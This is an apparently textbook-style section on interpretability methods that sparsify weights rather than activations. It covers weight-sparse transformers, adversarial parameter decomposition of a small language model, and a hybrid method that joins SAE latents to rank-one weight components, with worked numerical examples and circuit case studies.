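Transcoders and SAEs start from a learned dictionary, so the connections they reveal depend on the choice of directions. Two other methods apply sparsity to the weights themselves. One trains a new network in which nearly all weights are zero, so its connections are sparse on every input. The other splits the weights of an ordinary network into a sum of simple parts and tries to identify which parts the network needs for each input.

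### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They allowed all the weights to be nonzero at first, then gradually lowered the number. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

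With the number of nonzero weights fixed, making the model wider lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller. One reason is that the choice of which weights are nonzero also carries information, and a wider model has more positions to choose from. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, specifying that choice takes about log₂ 1000 + 1.44, or 11.4, bits per nonzero weight, on top of the bits for its value.

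To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is a connection. They pruned the model for each task as follows:

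1. Give every node a switch that is either on or off.
2. If a node is off, fix it at its mean activation over the training text.
3. Train the switches to lower the task loss and the number of nodes together, and take the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15.

At equal loss on the training text, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

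### Closing a string

One circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues describe how it works in full:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening quotation mark. One writes a positive value for either kind of mark. The other writes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first value as its key. The last token always sends the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark, whatever its kind.
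3. The head copies the second value to the last token, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts.

For example, if the opening mark has an attention score of 6 and ten other tokens have scores of 0, the head gives the opening mark e⁶/(e⁶ + 10), or about 98%, of its attention. If the second value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for any other token, the head writes about 0.98 or −0.98.

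The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could perhaps have found the circuit from the weights alone. That would be much harder for a second circuit, which determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. Its six channels have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217.

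The researchers put the bracket circuit to a more demanding test by using it to predict errors on new inputs. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. After N tokens, the average is about 1/N in a simple list and 2/N in a nested one. The circuit should therefore mistake a simple list for a nested one if an earlier comment contains an extra open bracket, and a long nested list for a simple one. The model made both mistakes, and the second occurred in the full model as well as the pruned one. These correct predictions are stronger evidence than a good score after pruning.

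### From sparse models to dense ones

The sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think such networks will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, and they have not yet managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the small models, some concepts remain spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

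The experiment shows that a network with sparse, fixed wiring can learn these tasks in a way people can follow. A dense network with the same loss may not be imitating such a network, because two networks can reach the same loss by different methods. Gao and colleagues report that largely the same tokens are hard for both kinds of model to predict, but this is weak evidence of imitation, since some tokens are probably hard for any model.

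The 16-fold difference is also hard to interpret because it depends on measuring the size of the dense model's circuits in neurons and channels. If that model stores features in superposition, its circuits might be large only because neurons and channels are the wrong units.

Gao and colleagues connected the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. A "bridge" before every attention and MLP layer maps between their activations. Each bridge resembles a TopK SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Training also runs mixed networks that switch from one model to the other partway through, and penalises differences between their predictions and the dense model's.

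The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and used the bridge to make the matching change in the dense one. When a string began with a double quotation mark, this sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing it with a single one. A similar change, meant to make the model treat a line beginning with "return" as if it began with "while", had a weaker effect. These edits show that the bridge finds directions that affect the dense model's output. As with similar tests of SAE latents, they don't show that the model itself uses exactly those directions. They also don't show that the two models share a circuit.

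### Writing weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition works on the trained network directly. Its basic part is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, which turns an activation vector h into (v · h)u. It reads one number along the direction v and writes it along the direction u. A weight matrix W becomes

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the n components leave over. Unlike a transcoder, this method keeps the network's own neurons, so every subset of the components is a possible set of weights for the same architecture.

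A matrix has infinitely many such decompositions, and the method's successive versions differ mainly in how they choose among them. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), estimated how much each component contributed to the output. Each component had as many weights as the whole network, which made the method too computationally demanding for large models. Its developers built the small network with 100 ReLU functions and 50 neurons to test this version.

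Stochastic parameter decomposition, later the same year, used rank-one components. It trained a separate network to predict which components matter on each input, and checked the predictions by removing random amounts of the others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presented the third version, which also checks removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. It was the first to decompose a full, though small, language model.

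In this adversarial version, each component has an importance gᵢ between 0 and 1 at every token. The test replaces W with

W′ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + sₙuₙvₙᵀ + s₀Δ,

where each sᵢ can be anywhere from gᵢ to 1, and s₀ anywhere from 0 to 1. A component with importance 1 has to stay as it is, while one with importance 0 may be present at any strength. Training lowers the importances and penalises any change in the model's predictions, both for random values of s and for values found by gradient ascent on the damage.

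A further penalty discourages components that combine unrelated functions. Rank one alone does not prevent this, because two components that write in the same direction add up to a single rank-one matrix:

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ.

Merging two components that are never needed together does not increase the number of important components per token. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore penalize each use of a component by about log₂(1 + N), where N is the number of times it is used in the batch. Two separate components used 1,000 times each have a total penalty of about 19,900, compared with 21,900 for a merged one used 2,000 times, so keeping them separate lowers the penalty by about one bit per use.

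### Why any combination must be removable

Removing all the unimportant components at once and checking that the output stays the same is not enough, because decompositions that have nothing to do with how the network works can pass this test. In the extreme case, one could build a lookup table by inventing a separate component for every training example, chosen to give the right output on that example, and calling all the others unimportant.

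For a smaller example of the problem, suppose a layer copies its two-dimensional input, so W is the 2×2 identity matrix, and the inputs are six unit vectors e₁ to e₆, each 30 degrees from the next. Two perpendicular components describe W exactly. One could instead use six components eᵢeᵢᵀ, each important only on its own input, and put the difference between their sum and W into Δ. On the input e₁, the first component alone gives the correct output, e₁.

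Now leave the second component on as well, which is allowed because it is unimportant on this input. With e₁ = (1, 0), the output becomes

(1, 0) + (0.75, 0.43) = (1.75, 0.43),

which is too long and points 14 degrees away from e₁. With all six components on and Δ removed, the output is three times too long. Requiring every combination to work therefore rules out the six-component description, though it uses fewer components per input than the correct one.

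Random removals can miss such problems when errors cancel. Suppose 100 unimportant components each change some output by an amount e, half of them upwards and half downwards. Scaling each component by a random factor between 0 and 1 typically changes the total by about 2.9e. An adversary who removes only the components that push the output down changes it by 50e. The capacity bounds for random patterns of features differed from those for every pattern for the same reason, because typical cases differ from worst cases.

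Being able to remove unneeded components in any combination also allows explanations to be added together. Suppose two prompts need different sets of components. Each prompt should still give the right output when both sets are present, since the components it doesn't need are harmless to it. Explanations of single prompts could then build up into an explanation of the whole network, which attribution graphs for single prompts don't guarantee.

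However, requiring full robustness may be too strict. In a network with superposition, unused components still produce a little interference, and an adversary can choose combinations in which this interference adds up. Bushnaq and colleagues leave open how much robustness an explanation needs.

### A decomposed language model

The decomposed model has four layers, 67 million parameters and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and was trained on part of the Pile. The decomposition covers all 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the embeddings. Of the 38,912 components, about 10,000 were ever noticeably important, and an average of 205 were important at each token. Even if all 205 belonged to the larger MLP matrices, they would contain fewer than 800,000 numbers in total, under 3% of the weights outside the embeddings.

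Each of these matrices is exactly a sum of at most 768 rank-one matrices, which makes at most 18,432 for all 24. The decomposition uses about half that many components. So overall it does not describe a much larger network than the original, although individual matrices could have more than 768 components.

The table gives the model's loss in nats when it runs on the components without Δ. The last column gives the share of total training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss during training.

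| Components used | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all | 2.72 | 82% |
| unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing the unimportant components raises the loss by 0.22 nats from 2.72, so together they still matter somewhat. However, this test simplifies the attention and MLP matrices of every layer at once, whereas the SAE that reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model with 10% of its compute replaced the activations of only one layer. The two models are also very different, so the comparison is rough.

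The decomposition withstands weak adversaries but not strong ones. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging removals, the KL divergence from the original predictions (zero if the probabilities are identical) was 0.83. It was 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give at most about 10.8, so the predictions after 320 steps were confidently wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much better robustness is achievable.

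### What the components do

Many components have a recognisable role. In the second layer, one query component and one key component are important on nearly every token and make the model attend to recent tokens. These two components extend over several heads, although researchers usually attribute this behaviour to a single "previous token head". Removing the query component reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

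Another query component has a high activation on most forms of "is" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, because a query affects attention only if there is a matching key. Two key components in the same layer provide matching keys, one responding to "it" and the other mainly to "there". A component can therefore have a high activation on an input without being important to the result.

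The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows how much the strict test changes a circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the fewest components that predict "her" after "lost" when all the others are removed. They found six, in two paths. One path carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other responds to the verb. With only these six components, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model.

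However, when an adversary could put back some of the removed components, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six components are enough to produce "her", but they do nothing to suppress other predictions. A circuit trained to resist the adversary had 150 components and kept the probability at 0.443. The researchers expect the same problem wherever people find circuits by removing everything else in one fixed way. Mean ablation, used on the weight-sparse models, is one such method, so the 12-node circuit passed an easier test than the 150-component one. The 12-node circuit's successful predictions on new inputs, and the damage from removing it, partly make up for this.

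The circuits are still incomplete explanations. They show which components influence which others on a prompt, but not the function that combines these influences at each neuron. The number of weights in use is therefore only an indirect measure of how simple the computation is.

### Components and transcoder latents

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, their components increased the loss less than either single-layer or cross-layer transcoders did. This held whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP layer or active parameters. But they had trained the components to preserve the model's predictions, and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they matched the training objectives, the components no longer had a clear advantage. The components still did about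 as well on objectives they had not been trained for, while the transcoders did not.

In the readability comparison, a language model had to pick out the one text in a group on which a component or latent was inactive. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, the components did about as well as transcoders trained on single layers.

The clearest difference was in splitting. As the number of available components rose from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. One would expect a stable count if the components reflected the network's own structure, but it does not show that they are the right ones, because a method can make the same mistake at every size.

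### Joining weights to activation features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, combine the two kinds of decomposition. An encoder like that of an SAE turns the residual stream into n latents, of which about 32 are active per token. Each latent also acts as the switch for one rank-one component. If x is the input to the matrix W, the method approximates

Wx ≈ g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + … + gₙ(vₙ · x)uₙ,

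where gᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the error in this output and the error in rebuilding the residual stream from the latents. If instead each switch is on exactly when vᵢ · x is positive, every term becomes ReLU(vᵢ · x)uᵢ, and the result is a transcoder for a single matrix.

The method is easier to use in large models because it measures the error directly at the matrix. Cao and colleagues tested it on one matrix each from GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. A language model asked to pick the odd one out of five texts succeeded 68%, 62% and 57% of the time, respectively, compared with 20% for guessing. In their own runs of the adversarial method, the success rates were 37%, 20% and 22%. They followed that method's published training procedure, but it is unclear whether the method itself fails on larger models or needs different settings there.

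In this method, active latents and active components agree by design. For an independent check, Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each matrix's output and found the SAE latent that each component affected most. A language model then rated, on a scale from 1 to 3, how similar the texts that activated the component were to those that activated the latent. The average rating was higher than for random pairs by 1.02 in GPT-2, 0.30 in Gemma and 0.61 in Qwen. Transcoder components did about as well. For the adversarial components, the differences from random pairs were 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17.

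The components also had some selective effect on activations. In Qwen, removing the components most relevant to one SAE latent concentrated the change on that latent 6.7 times as much as removing random components did, but only about 5% of the total change fell on that latent.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 to study the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved. In one of them, Cao and colleagues found a query component for prepositions and a key component for names and pronouns, which responded more strongly to repeated ones. Removing this pair from the weights greatly weakened the head's attention to the second "John". But they found no component specific to "Mary" in the head that copies her name, so some components are broader than the mechanism they are meant to explain.

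Unlike the adversarial version, the method does not require its components to add up to W, or the inactive ones to be harmless when switched on. The six components in the plane would pass its training test, since each one reproduces its own input and output exactly. When Cao and colleagues added random removals to the transcoder version, its readability fell close to chance in all three models. They did not manage to adapt the adversarial removals, but they still think removability could be valuable.

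So far, sparse activations and sparse weights agree mainly where training makes them agree. The separate SAE gives some independent support, but it also favors sparse activations, as do the methods whose components matched it well. Components chosen only for their effect on the output matched it weakly in GPT-2 and Qwen and not at all in Gemma. Since those components were barely readable in the two larger models, it isn't yet clear whether the two kinds of sparsity differ or the adversarial decompositions were poor.
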